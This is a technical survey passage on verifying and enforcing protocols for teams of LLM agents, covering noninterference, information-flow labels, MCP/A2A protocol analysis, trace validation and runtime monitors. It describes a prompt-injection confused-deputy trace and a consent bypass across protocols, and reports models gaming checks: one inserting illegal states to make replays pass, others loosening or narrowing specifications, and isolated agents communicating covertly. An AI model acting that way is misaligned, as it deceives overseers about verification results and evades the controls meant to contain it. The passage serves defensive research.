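Programmers know this as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use fault. *Ring-0 by Default* found the same fault in how coding agents edit files. Of the tools it examined, only Claude Code's own write tool compares versions before writing. The deploy tool can do the same, as long as it compares and deploys in one uninterrupted step.

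*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, applies a similar rule to data that leaves the system. Each permission works once and covers one agent, one destination, the exact content being sent and the versions of the data it is based on. Tying a permission to a task would be too loose. AGNTCY's example of a task-based permission names the A2A task, the action and the resource, but permission to "deploy the release" within a task would cover version 9 as well as version 8.

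### Why secrecy needs two runs

Suppose release 8 may contain a fix for a security flaw that the team has not announced. Only the build agent has access to the secret *h*, which is 1 if the fix is there and 0 if it isn't. The ordinary invariant "the public log never mentions the fix" isn't enough to keep *h* secret.

If the fix is there, the build agent runs an extra test before it writes "built" in the public log. The developer agent writes "documented" in the same log. The two agents take turns, and the build agent goes first.

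| Turn | Without the fix (*h* = 0) | With the fix (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, build agent | Writes "built" | Runs the extra test |
| 2, developer agent | Writes "documented" | Writes "documented" |
| 3, build agent | Has nothing left to do | Writes "built" |

Anyone who knows that the agents take turns can work out *h* from the order of the two log entries. Neither run contains a state that a checker could flag as bad, because the leak is only in the difference between the runs.

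Noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982, rules out such differences. Let *V* be everything an observer sees, *p* the public input and σ the schedule, which says whose turn it is at each step. The secret must make no difference:

$$V(p,h,\sigma)=V(p,h',\sigma)\quad\text{for all } p,\,h,\,h',\,\sigma.$$

A model checker can test this by running two copies of the system side by side, with the same public input and schedule but different secrets. Each state of the combined model contains one state of each copy, so the checker can compare the two runs by checking an invariant on single states of the combined model. Here, the invariant is that one log is always the beginning of the other. After turn 1, one log is "built" and the other is empty, which is allowed. After turn 2, the logs are "built, documented" and "documented", so the checker reports a leak.

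This makes the search much larger. A model with *N* states can have up to *N*² pairs of states, so the 7.7 million states of Xia and colleagues' report-writing protocol could become about 59 trillion pairs.

A model that lets the agents act in any order can miss a leak, because both logs are then possible whether or not the fix is there. In the real system, the agents take turns and the log reveals the secret. The copies therefore have to follow the same schedule, and the checker has to try every schedule.

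Language models make the strict definition hard to meet. *GIF* (2026) argues that any token, or piece of text, in a model's input may slightly affect everything the model writes afterwards. A rule that allows no influence would then forbid nearly every output that follows a secret. *GIF* instead estimates how much information about one part of the input an observer could recover from the output, and a policy sets the limit.

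### Information-flow labels for agents

Most recent work uses labels instead of comparing runs. As *SPA* (2026) explains, a confidentiality label records how secret a piece of data is, and an integrity label records how much the system can trust it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the more secret confidentiality label and the less trusted integrity label. FIDES, one such system, keeps a pair of labels for everything its planning model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts labelling with ordinary access control, which allows or denies an agent's request for a resource but does not follow the data afterwards.

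A program that updates labels during a single run can miss leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows this for CaMeL, a defence in which one language model plans without seeing untrusted data and another reads that data but cannot call tools. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. But if the secret causes the program to skip the line, the variable keeps its public label, and its unchanged value reveals the secret. Comparing a run that skips the line with one that executes it would expose the leak, because the variable ends with a different value in each.

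Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a language model writes and runs along the way. They checked the proof in Lean. In a banking test, their agent performed about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off, and withstood attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the agent's plan had marked untrusted data as trustworthy, which the language permits.

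The theorem does not cover concurrent agents. A program in this language evaluates one expression at a time, and even a side conversation has to end before the main one continues, so the leak through the public log could not arise. The theorem also does not account for whether a program finishes. This matters more in a team, because an agent waiting for an answer can notice that another agent has stopped. If a deadlock occurs only for some secrets, the waiting agent could learn something about the secret from it.

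Some other systems handle more than one agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent may read untrusted data and still use tools, within limits that depend on what it has read. It returns a sealed answer, and the main agent must take on the answer's label to read it. *APPA* (2026) has theorems for child agents and for merging their results. Its rules can also require an event, such as an approval, before a call. But its history of events only grows, so an approval of version 8 would still satisfy the rule after the change to version 9, unless the recorded event names the version. *SafeFlow* (2026) follows untrusted data through the messages and tool calls of several agents and applies fixed rules before an unsafe action takes effect. A language model prepares part of the evidence for these rules, so the same events may lead to different verdicts.

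None of this seems to amount to a noninterference proof for agents acting on shared data at the same time. One difficulty is that labels spread quickly in a team. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with five agents that share 20 tool calls. Once an agent has seen sensitive data, every later call it makes counts as sensitive and may be blocked. With four sensitive calls placed at random, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central orchestrator than when agents contacted each other directly, and about three points higher when the agents formed a ring. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, as did adding agents, but in a fully connected team the number of connections to watch grows from 10 with five agents to 190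 with 20.

The order of calls matters too, because a label affects only what comes later. A build agent that runs its tests before it reads a password can report the results freely. Gregory and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 orders for each task, but processed the calls one at a time and never allowed a label to be lowered. They also used no language model, so their figures measure how labels spread, not how much useful work a real team would lose.

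### AgentRFC's eleven principles

In the March preprint *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) checked the agent protocols themselves for leaks and related faults. They studied MCP, A2A, the negotiation protocol ANP and two protocols abbreviated ACP, one for communication between agents and the other for connecting code editors with coding agents.

They first collected each protocol's documents and extracted every clause that affects behaviour or trust. MCP's eight documents yielded 37 such clauses. For each one, they noted who must act, how binding the rule is and whether the wording is ambiguous. They then translated the clauses into TLA+ and kept three kinds of action apart:

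- Protocol actions are steps that the specification allows, such as a tool call.
- Environment actions are accidents, such as an expired token.
- Adversary actions are an attacker's steps, such as planting instructions in a tool's output, claiming capabilities falsely or delegating too much.

Because of this separation, a counterexample shows whether the fault requires an attacker or can happen in normal use. Zheng and Zhang wrote eleven principles as invariants and checked each one separately with TLC, which would otherwise stop at the first violation.

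| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent that acts has a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of tools or skills to its owner |
| Delegation | Agents delegate only their own capabilities |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change an agent's core instructions |
| Consent | Sensitive operations need the user's explicit agreement |
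| Audit | There are at least as many audit records as messages |
| Fail-secure defaults | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credentials | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Wire format | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The session rules cover every state that can occur |
| Composition safety | Security properties survive when protocols are joined |

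Some of the formulas do not match the principles they stand for. Under the delegation principle, passing a power on must not enlarge it, but the formula compares each delegation with the sender's original capabilities. It would reject the developer agent's legitimate handover of "test" to the reviewer agent, because the developer agent received "test" from the build agent. The audit formula compares only totals, so recording one message twice can hide the failure to record another.

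TLC found 33 violations across the five protocols. Zheng and Zhang sort the results of their checks into these categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Specification failure | The specification allows the fault because a rule is missing or too weak |
| Implementation failure | The specification forbids the fault, but the software permits it |
| Both | The rule is weak and the software is unsafe as well |
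| Model failure | The model contains an unsupported assumption, so the fault is not real |
| Ambiguity failure | The documents do not settle what should happen |
| Pass | The property holds in both the specification and the software |

The model and ambiguity categories are a strength because they allow for mistakes by the modeller. ANP, which exists only as a white paper, has the highest share of ambiguity failures.

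### Joining protocols through a bridge

A property that two protocols each satisfy on their own can fail when a program connects them. Suppose the release team adds a gateway that reads tool outputs through MCP and opens A2A tasks for other agents. The build agent accepts deployment requests from the gateway because it assumes the gateway has checked them.

1. An MCP tool returns a bug report in which an outsider has planted a false instruction.
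2. The gateway's language model takes the text for a genuine request.
3. The gateway uses its own authority to open an A2A task that asks the build agent to deploy.
4. The build agent sees a valid request from a sender it trusts, and deploys.

The whole trace appears only in a model that joins MCP and A2A, because the planted text arrives in MCP tool output and the delegation happens over A2A. In the joined model, the gateway is a confused deputy. Each protocol's security depends on an assumption about where its requests come from, and the other protocol makes that assumption false.

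Zheng and Zhang built five joined models with a total of 21 invariants, and TLC found violations of 20. Three of the models join two protocols (tool with delegation, tool with capability, and delegation with capability), one chains two tool servers, and one links separate groups of agents that delegate to each other. All five invariants for the chained servers failed, including one that forbids passing credentials on. Zheng and Zhang say that chained servers are the most widely deployed of the five arrangements.

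In another of their patterns, one protocol requires consent for an operation and the other doesn't, so a request can avoid the consent requirement by using the second protocol. This could matter a great deal in practice. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, describes human approval as the main and often the only defence against harmful actions by agents.

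### How much the violation counts mean

The 33 violations differ in seriousness. Zheng and Zhang distinguish a specification's binding rules from its recommendations, from requirements that only their framework imposes, and from areas that a protocol leaves open. Of the nine examples they classify this way, two concern binding rules. One is MCP's rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs, which the reference software kit did not do. They do not give this breakdown for all 33 violations.

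Many violations also follow almost directly from what a specification omits. A2A sets no limit on delegation, so if the model lets an attacker delegate too much, the attacker violates the delegation principle by doing so. If a protocol doesn't require audit records and the model therefore creates none, the first message violates the audit principle. TLC adds little here, since a careful reader could find these gaps without it. The result is still useful as a list of what a developer has to supply.

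Zheng and Zhang report that the ACP for communication between agents failed four of the seven principles they checked. The matrix covers five protocols and eleven principles, so some of its 55 cells were probably never tested, and 33 of 55 isn't a failure rate.

The 20 violations in joined models need similar caution. Zheng and Zhang write that analysing the protocols one by one could not have detected any of them. This is partly true by definition, because the invariants refer to the bridge, which single-protocol models don't contain. One invariant also requires that a gap in one protocol should not "correlate with state changes in the other", which a single state cannot show. Checking this properly would take two copies of the joined system, one with the gap and one without. The only invariant that held, isolation in the model of linked groups, did so because of how Zheng and Zhang built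 the model.

The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, which weakens the passes but not the counterexamples.

The biggest uncertainty is whether real software has these faults. Zheng and Zhang write in the preprint's introduction that 42 tests on software kits and reference servers confirmed violations, but in the discussion they describe the same testing as ongoing. They are withholding the full traces of the joined models until the affected developers have had time to respond. They promise a complete version, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Until it does, their strongest contribution is the method and the idea of composition safety, which *InterSAGE* has since adopted in its threat model.

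### MCP and A2A since March 2026

Both main protocols have changed since the preprint. The preprint cites the November 2024 version of MCP, although it also discusses authorization rules that were added only in 2025. The table compares its findings with the later releases.

| Principle | Finding in the preprint | After the 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Capability attestation | Signing A2A's Agent Cards is optional | A2A 1.0 supports signed cards, and signing is still optional |
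| Delegation | A2A sets no limits | A paused task can pass its request for authorization up the chain, but A2A does not define how far the answer extends |
| Consent | MCP only recommends it | MCP still only recommends it |
| Audit | Logging is optional in MCP | MCP is phasing out its own logging feature and points to outside tools |
| Credentials | MCP does not revoke them when a session closes | MCP has no sessions, so the formula no longer applies |

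The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a way to verify an agent's identity, but the cards do not limit what the agent may do. A2A requires a check of the caller's rights on every operation, as AGNTCY notes, but leaves the rules for that check to each developer. The working draft of A2A's next version adds that a permission obtained while a task is paused does not automatically cover later messages in that task. This rule would help against stale approvals if developers enforce it.

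The Model Context Protocol's July release ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so a client may not reuse them with another server. This rules out one way of misusing credentials, but the listed changes do not limit delegation or require audit records.

The same release may have introduced a new security gap. According to the security vendor Mindgard, the redesigned Tasks extension lacks a rule that ties a task to the caller who started it, so anyone who has a task's identifier could read its result, answer its questions or cancel it. A model of the release team should therefore let any agent that learns the deployment task's identifier do all three, unless the team's server checks who is calling.

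## Checking that the model matches the running system

When TLC finds no violation, the result applies to the running agents only if the model includes everything they can do. If the model leaves something out, TLC's result does not show the omission.

Developers can compare the model with the code in three ways. They can replay a counterexample to test whether the code reproduces that run of the model. They can also use trace validation to check whether the model allows recorded runs of the code, or write a refinement proof to show that the model allows every run of the code.

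### Replaying a counterexample

A developer can test a counterexample by trying to make the code take the same steps. For the release team's first deadlock, a programmer replaces both language models with stubs, small programs that return prepared replies, and holds back each agent's second lock request until both agents hold their first lock. If both agents then hang, the code has the fault. If the lock service cancels one request instead, the concurrency model is missing a rule. Because the stubs' replies are prepared, the test can't show whether the agents would take these steps with real language models.

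*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with an AI system that reads a program's source code, writes a TLA+ model, checks it with TLC and tries to reproduce each violation. The system first uses only the program's public interface, then adds pauses between calls, then sets up a starting state such as one left by a crash, and finally adds pauses inside the code. It is not allowed to load an illegal state or call private functions. With one well-placed pause, it made a rare race in libgomp, a GCC library for parallel programs, cause a deadlock every time. The bug had been there for at least five years.

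Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or its properties. A developer who reported every counterexample as a bug would have been wrong about half the time. Zheng and Zhang's unfinished tests on MCP and A2A software also matter because a counterexample can come from such a mistake.

If a language model writes the replay, someone should check how it reaches the failure. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. In six cases, Sonnet broke the rules and put an illegal state into the running program to make the replay succeed.

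Replaying traces by hand is practical when there are only a few. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) turned a 34-state counterexample into a 150-line test. The framework (CCF) is a Microsoft platform that keeps copies of one transaction log on several servers. A failed replay is harder to interpret than a successful one, because either the model is wrong or the test missed the right timing.

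Developers can also replay runs that contain no violation. Engineers at the database company MongoDB (2025) generated a test for each of the 4,913 runs of a model of how mobile devices merge conflicting edits. The tests exercised every branch of the merging code, compared with 21% for handwritten tests and 92% for millions of random ones. But each run had only three participants making one edit each. Because the tests are generated from the model, there is also no test for a step that the code can take but the model lacks.

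### Testing recorded traces

Trace validation starts from the code. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe the procedure:

1. Add logging wherever the program changes something shared, for example when it sends a message or takes a lock.
2. Run the program with varied delays and failures, and merge the logs into one sequence.
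3. Require each action in the model to agree with the current line of the log before moving to the next line.
4. Have TLC search for a path through the model that matches the whole log.

Let *S* be the set of finite runs that the model allows, and *T* the set of runs that fit the log, with any value permitted for whatever the log omits. The trace passes if

$$S\cap T\neq\varnothing.$$

The release team's stale approval shows how this works. After finding the leak, the team changes its model so that the deploy tool compares versions and deploys in one step. A state now consists of the current version, the set of approved versions and the set of deployed versions. It starts as (8, ∅, ∅), and the model has three actions:

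- Approve adds the current version to the approved set.
- Change raises the version by one.
- Deploy adds the current version to the deployed set, but only if that version has approval.

No run of this model deploys an unapproved version, so TLC finds no violation. But suppose nobody has changed the real tool. The build agent still checks the approval first, and the tool then deploys whatever version is current. A test run produces this log:

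| Log entry | Matching action in the model | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer agent approves 8 | Approve | (8, {8}, ∅) |
| The build agent checks the current version and finds an approval | None needed, because no variable changes | (8, {8}, ∅) |
| The developer agent changes the version to 9 | Change | (9, {8}, ∅) |
| The tool deploys 9 | None, because 9 has no approval | No match |

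TLC rejects the trace and can show the longest initial part that matches the model, which here ends after the third entry. It cannot produce a counterexample, because no single run can show why every path failed. The developer then has to decide whether the model or the code is wrong, and in this case it is the code.

One accepted trace is weak evidence. The same faulty tool would have passed if the developer agent had made its change after the deployment, or if the log had contained only the approval, the check and the word "deployed". With that shorter log, TLC would have filled in version 8 as the deployed version. Sparse logs also make the search larger. In a test by Cirstea and colleagues in which 16 programs had to agree on whether to commit a transaction, TLC needed 91 states with a full log and about 557,000 with only the event names.

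Merging logs from several agents is difficult because a tool call takes effect at some unknown moment between the request and the reply. Cheng and colleagues record when each operation starts and ends, then have TLC search for an order that fits. They took this method from *OmniLink* (2026), which validates traces of unmodified concurrent systems. If a code change and a deployment overlap, however, TLC may accept the harmless order even if the harmful one occurred. Logging the version that the tool deployed would prevent this.

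The effort required varies widely. For CCF's main protocol, Howard and colleagues added the logging in about a day, but needed two engineer-months to get most traces to match the model. A second, simpler model took one engineer-week. The work exposed a bug that let a server discard committed entries. Existing tests had triggered this bug but checked too little to detect it.

MongoDB spent ten weeks on an earlier attempt at trace validation, and no trace matched. Recording a consistent state of a multithreaded program took a month. The model also treated the handover from the old leader to the new one as a single step, while the code did it in two. The engineers knew about this simplification from the start but ran out of time to correct it. They now recommend modelling events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. Agent systems should therefore be easier to validate than databases,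 since their messages and tool calls usually pass through software that can log them.

### Proving that the code refines the model

Code refines a model if every run of the code is also a run of the model:

$$B_{\text{code}}\subseteq B_{\text{model}}.$$

A common way to prove this is to define a function *f* that translates each state of the code into a state of the model, and then show two things:

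1. *f* translates every starting state of the code into a starting state of the model.
2. For every step from *s* to *s*′ that the code can take, either *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′) or the model has a step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*s*′).

It follows, one step at a time, that the model can match any run of the code, whatever its length.

Suppose the release team's new deploy tool takes a lock, compares the versions, publishes the release and lets go of the lock. The function *f* ignores the lock, so publishing is the only step that changes the model's state, and that step has to match Deploy. The step matches only if the version cannot change between the comparison and the publication. The proof must therefore show that every program that can change the version takes the same lock, and it fails if the developer agent can edit the version file directly.

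Cirstea and colleagues call such a proof for a whole distributed program "daunting", partly because ordinary programming languages give no explicit control over which steps run without interruption. Howard and colleagues decided against full verification because it needs a large upfront investment and they did not want to rewrite CCF. Khan's proofs cover purpose-built reference programs, not an existing agent framework. For most teams, a lock service or a deploy tool would be a more realistic target for proof than the whole orchestration.

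A refinement proof can rest on false assumptions about the network, the storage or the compiler. It also doesn't guarantee progress, because a program that never takes a step satisfies both refinement conditions. It doesn't guarantee secrecy either. If the model allows the agents to act in any order, code that makes them take turns still refines it, even though taking turns reveals the build agent's secret in the public log.

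### How well language models write the model

All three methods need a model, and language models now write many of them. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, asked language models to write TLA+ models of eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to the programs that keep copies of a database consistent. The systems had between 175 and 5,360 lines of code. The benchmark has four measures:

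- Syntax: whether the TLA+ parser accepts the model, with partial credit for correct actions.
- Running: the share of the model's actions that TLC can carry out without an error.
- Agreement with traces: the share of the code's logged actions that the model reproduces.
- Invariants: the share of required safety and liveness properties that hold in the model.

The language models had little trouble with the simple lock. Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that several servers use to agree on one log, was much harder. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote models good enough for the last two measures, even though the benchmark counted the best of five attempts. The Specula team reran the tests with newer language models for a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. The team published Specula's own scores in July.

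| Language model and task | Syntax | Running | Agreement with traces | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on Etcd's Raft, 2025 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| The same, translating the code statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
| Eleven leading language models on eleven systems, May 2026 | Mostly near 100% | 30% to 92% | About 46% on average | About 41% on average |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on five other systems, July 2026 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
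| Specula with Opus 4.8 on the same five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 on the same five | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

The rows show progress, but they are not strictly comparable because the systems differ and the May tests checked each recorded step separately instead of following a whole trace. The model in the second row satisfied 92% of the required properties but reproduced only 15% of the code's actions, so a model can pass nearly every check and still describe the real system badly.

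SIGOPS's article traces many of these errors to textbook examples. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The model Claude Sonnet wrote kept both, so it could count votes that had been replaced. A real server also updates its round number when it receives a message from a later round. The model ignored such messages, so it left out states that occur in every election. A language model could make a similar mistake with MCP by modelling the sessions that older versions had.

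Prose seems to be a worse starting point than code, which matters for protocols that exist mainly as documents. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were written from natural language, at best 26.6% of runs produced valid syntax and 8.6% passed TLC.

The team that reported Specula's perfect score also built the benchmark and wrote the invariants for these five systems. Specula's bug reports are more independent evidence. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. On the five systems in the table, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. A typical check took 3.7 hours and cost $57. Specula had to repair its first model of each of the 48 systems, none of which was an agent framework.

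### Repairs that hide the fault

If a trace doesn't match the formal model, a language model that has to make the check pass may loosen the formal model until almost any trace would match. While modelling Kudu, a data store that uses Raft, Specula's agent let each new message overwrite the end of a server's log. The recorded traces then matched, but the formal model also allowed a delayed message to delete committed entries, which the real code prevents. TLC caught this because the formal model violated a safety property.

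The opposite repair removes behaviour. Suppose TLC finds that the release team can deploy version 9 under the approval for version 8. A language model could make the error disappear by changing the TLA+ specification to forbid code changes between approval and deployment. The safety property would then hold, but only because the specification no longer includes the situation the property was meant to test. Xia and colleagues' simplified protocols, which lost some branches and retries, carry a similar risk.

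Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject a model that has become too strict. This works only if a recorded run contains behaviour that the model wrongly rules out. Test runs are least likely to record rare orders of events, which are the main reason for using a model checker.

A more direct safeguard is to list situations that the model must be able to reach, such as "the developer agent changes the code after an approval and before the deployment". For each one, the developer uses TLC to check the claim that it never happens. TLC should find a counterexample, and if it finds none, the repair has removed the situation from the model. Each item takes one short check, and the language model making the repairs should not be able to edit the list.

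### When to check again

A model that once matched the code can stop matching after an ordinary change. CCF's first election code counted votes correctly, but its developers did not update it properly when they added a way to replace servers, so two leaders could have won the same election. A fix for another bug passed every test and went into the code, but months later TLC showed that it was unsafe. CCF's developers merge about 16 changes a week, so Howard and colleagues added trace validation to its automatic tests.

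Agent systems also change when nobody edits their code, for example when a team switches to a language model that groups its tool calls differently.

| Event | What may no longer match | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Update of a framework or software kit | The order of steps, or which steps are uninterrupted | Validate new traces |
| New version of MCP or A2A | The messages and states | Revise the model, run TLC, then validate new traces |
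| Different language model | Which actions an agent takes together | Validate traces with new model replies |
| New prompt | The possible replies, or the order of an agent's steps | Compare new replies with the model's list of outcomes |
| New agent, tool or permission | Who can act, and on what | Revise the model and run TLC |
| Rejected trace or unexpected reply in live use | Depends on the log | Find the cause before changing the model |

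Some new prompts leave the old result valid. If a prompt only makes the reviewer agent reject more releases, the result still holds because the model already allows a rejection every time. If the prompt lets the agent approve a release on conditions, the model needs a new outcome. After a framework update, recorded replies are usually enough to produce new traces, which saves the cost of calling the language model. Old counterexamples are worth keeping as tests because a later change can bring the same fault back.

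### Channels that the model leaves out

Agents can affect each other through things nobody thought of as channels, such as a temporary folder, a shared memory store or the comments on an outside website. Suppose the release team uses the safe lock order. The build agent takes both locks and then waits for a file called "ready", which the developer agent writes only after testing its change. The developer agent needs the locks for its test, so both agents wait forever, but a model that contains only the locks has no deadlock.

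Agents may also find channels that developers tried to rule out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

To find such channels, a developer can list every folder, network address and account that each agent's process can reach. Anything that one agent can change and another can read is a possible channel, even if no current prompt mentions it. The operating system's records of opened files and network connections are a better source than the agents' tool logs, because a script that an agent runs may open files without making another tool call. But a record of a connection to an outside service may not show what the agent read or wrote there.

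When a list like this can't be complete, the developer can add a channel to the model that lets any agent send any message to any other at any time. Properties that still hold do not depend on keeping the agents apart. For example, the rule that the tool deploys only approved versions would still hold if the tool itself verifies who sent each approval, but a claim that the developer agent cannot learn about an unannounced security fix would fail. To catch deadlocks like the one over the "ready" file, the model must also let agents wait for messages on this channel. Almost any team can then deadlock unless every wait has a time limit.

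## Enforcing the protocol while agents run

A language model may not follow a protocol even when a developer has proved the protocol correct and matched it to the code. Software therefore has to enforce part of the protocol while the agents run, by checking each action before it takes effect.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor knows the steps so far and the step that an agent wants to take next, and it can refuse that step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

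1. The monitor watches a single run, so the rule has to classify each run as good or bad without reference to other runs.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step might have put things right.
3. The monitor has to refuse after a finite number of steps, so every bad run needs a finite beginning that already contains the violation.

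The first part excludes strict secrecy, or noninterference, because checking it requires comparing two runs. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as "the build agent writes nothing to the public log after it reads the secret". This rule prevents the leak but also forbids harmless entries.

The third part excludes liveness properties such as "the reviewer agent eventually answers". A deadline can turn this into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. The monitor can detect a missed deadline and raise an alarm or cancel the release, but it can't stop time or make the reviewer agent answer. Schneider notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property.

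Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents whose tool calls nobody can undo. Ray's gate allows or blocks each call before it happens. It must block every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would enforce every safety property. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties whose violations it can recognise with the memory it has.

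The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it also stops the runs in which the confirmation would have come. A system that queues payments, as Atomix does, could hold each one until its confirmation arrives, unless the confirmation depends on the payment having gone through.

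The theorem also assumes that the gate's checks return correct results. The gate can look up whether release 8 has an approval, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires judgement, and a gate that relies on a language model for this will make mistakes.

### A state machine for the release team

Typestate, an older idea from programming languages, suits such rules well. An object's type determines which operations a program may ever perform on it. Its typestate, as *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) defines the term, determines which of those operations the program may perform at a given moment. For example, a program may read a file only while the file is open. Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* describes the original design, for a language developed at IBM, in which the compiler checks the order of operations on every path through the program.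 With a language model, a monitor has to track the state during the run instead.

The release team's protocol needs four states:

| State | Permitted actions and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| Working | Change the code → Working; request a review → In review |
| In review | Approve → Approved; reject → Working; change the code → Working |
| Approved | Deploy → Released; change the code → Working |
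| Released | None |

Deployment is possible only in the Approved state, and any change to the code ends that state. The table below traces two runs that differ after the approval.

| Step | Legal run | State afterwards | Rejected run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request a review of version 8 | In review | Request a review of version 8 | In review |
| 2 | Approve | Approved | Approve | Approved |
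| 3 | Deploy | Released | Change the code to version 9 | Working |
| 4 | | | Deploy | Refused, still Working |

After the refusal, the team can request a review of version 9 and carry on. The machine also handles a change during the review, because an approval that arrives in the Working state has no effect.

This works only if every code change passes through the monitor and the monitor finishes one action before it admits the next. Otherwise the developer agent could change the code after the monitor checks the state and before the tool deploys the release.

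### Concordat's protocols

Milad Sikaroudi's *Concordat*, from October 2026, applies typestate to language models. A developer writes an agent as a Python class whose methods are its tools. A line above each method names the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. From these lines the library builds a protocol

$$P=(S,A,s_0,F,\delta),$$

where *S* is a finite set of states, *A* a finite set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state and *F* the set of final states. The function δ gives the possible next states for an action in a given state. There may be several, because the next state can depend on what a tool returns. The actions for which δ has an entry in state *s* form the set allowed(*s*). Concordat accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

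1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every allowed action has at least one next state.
4. Every state is reachable from the start.
5. Every state has a path to a final state.

The release team's machine meets all five conditions. If a rejection led to a separate state with no way out, the machine would fail the fifth condition unless the developer declared that state final. The condition guarantees only that a path to a final state exists, so endless rejections are still possible, as in ZipperGen. The machine also can't complete a path that depends on a successful tool call if the tool always fails.

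On each turn, Concordat gives the language model only the tools in allowed(*s*). If the model requests another tool, it gets an error message and the tool does not run. In the first live test, hiding tools unexpectedly led the model to treat an earlier result as unreliable, because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that the list changes, and each tool result now ends with the actions currently allowed.

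Concordat also switches off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state the last one left. This prevents the out-of-order effects that Khan found in LangGraph. But it removes concurrency within the agent instead of analysing it, so lookups that could safely run together have to run one at a time. Two agents with separate sessions can still interfere with each other.

Some steps require a human decision. The model can request such a step, but a function supplied by the application returns the decision, and approval and rejection lead to different states. A developer could connect this function to the reviewer agent instead of a person, and the library would still treat the answer as a human decision.

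Each agent can also have a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars, which it splits when it hands work to another agent. An agent with 50,000 tokens that gives away 20,000 keeps 30,000, so the two can't use the same tokens twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the same agent could give away −10,000 tokens and end up with 60,000. Budgets limit how long an agent can loop, but they don't prevent livelock.

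### Subclasses that bypass approval

Suppose a colleague writes a subclass of the build agent that adds a "hotfix" tool leading directly from Working to Released. Concordat will not create this subclass. If we delete all the new actions from any run of a subclass, Concordat requires what remains to be a run that the parent allows. The subclass may also enter one of the parent's states only when the parent could be in that state too.

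To check this, the library searches pairs (*q*, *K*), where *q* is the subclass's state and *K* is the set of states the parent could be in. The search starts at (Working, {Working}). "Hotfix" is a new action, so *K* remains {Working}, but *q* becomes Released. Released is not in *K*, so the search stops and prints the forbidden path and the route the parent requires. Every human step in the parent must also remain a human step in the subclass.

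The check compares the names of states and actions, not what the tools do. If the colleague declared that "hotfix" starts and ends in Working, the class would pass even if the tool's code published the release. Somebody still has to review new tools that can reach the deployment server.

### Pressure from airline customers

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The standard agent had this rule only in its prompt. The Concordat agent had a two-state protocol. It could look things up at any time but could change bookings only in the state "confirmed", which it entered when the customer's message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other customer message ended that state.

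With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 always followed the rule and passed 44 of 50 tasks under each arrangement. Sikaroudi then told the customers to object the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
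| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

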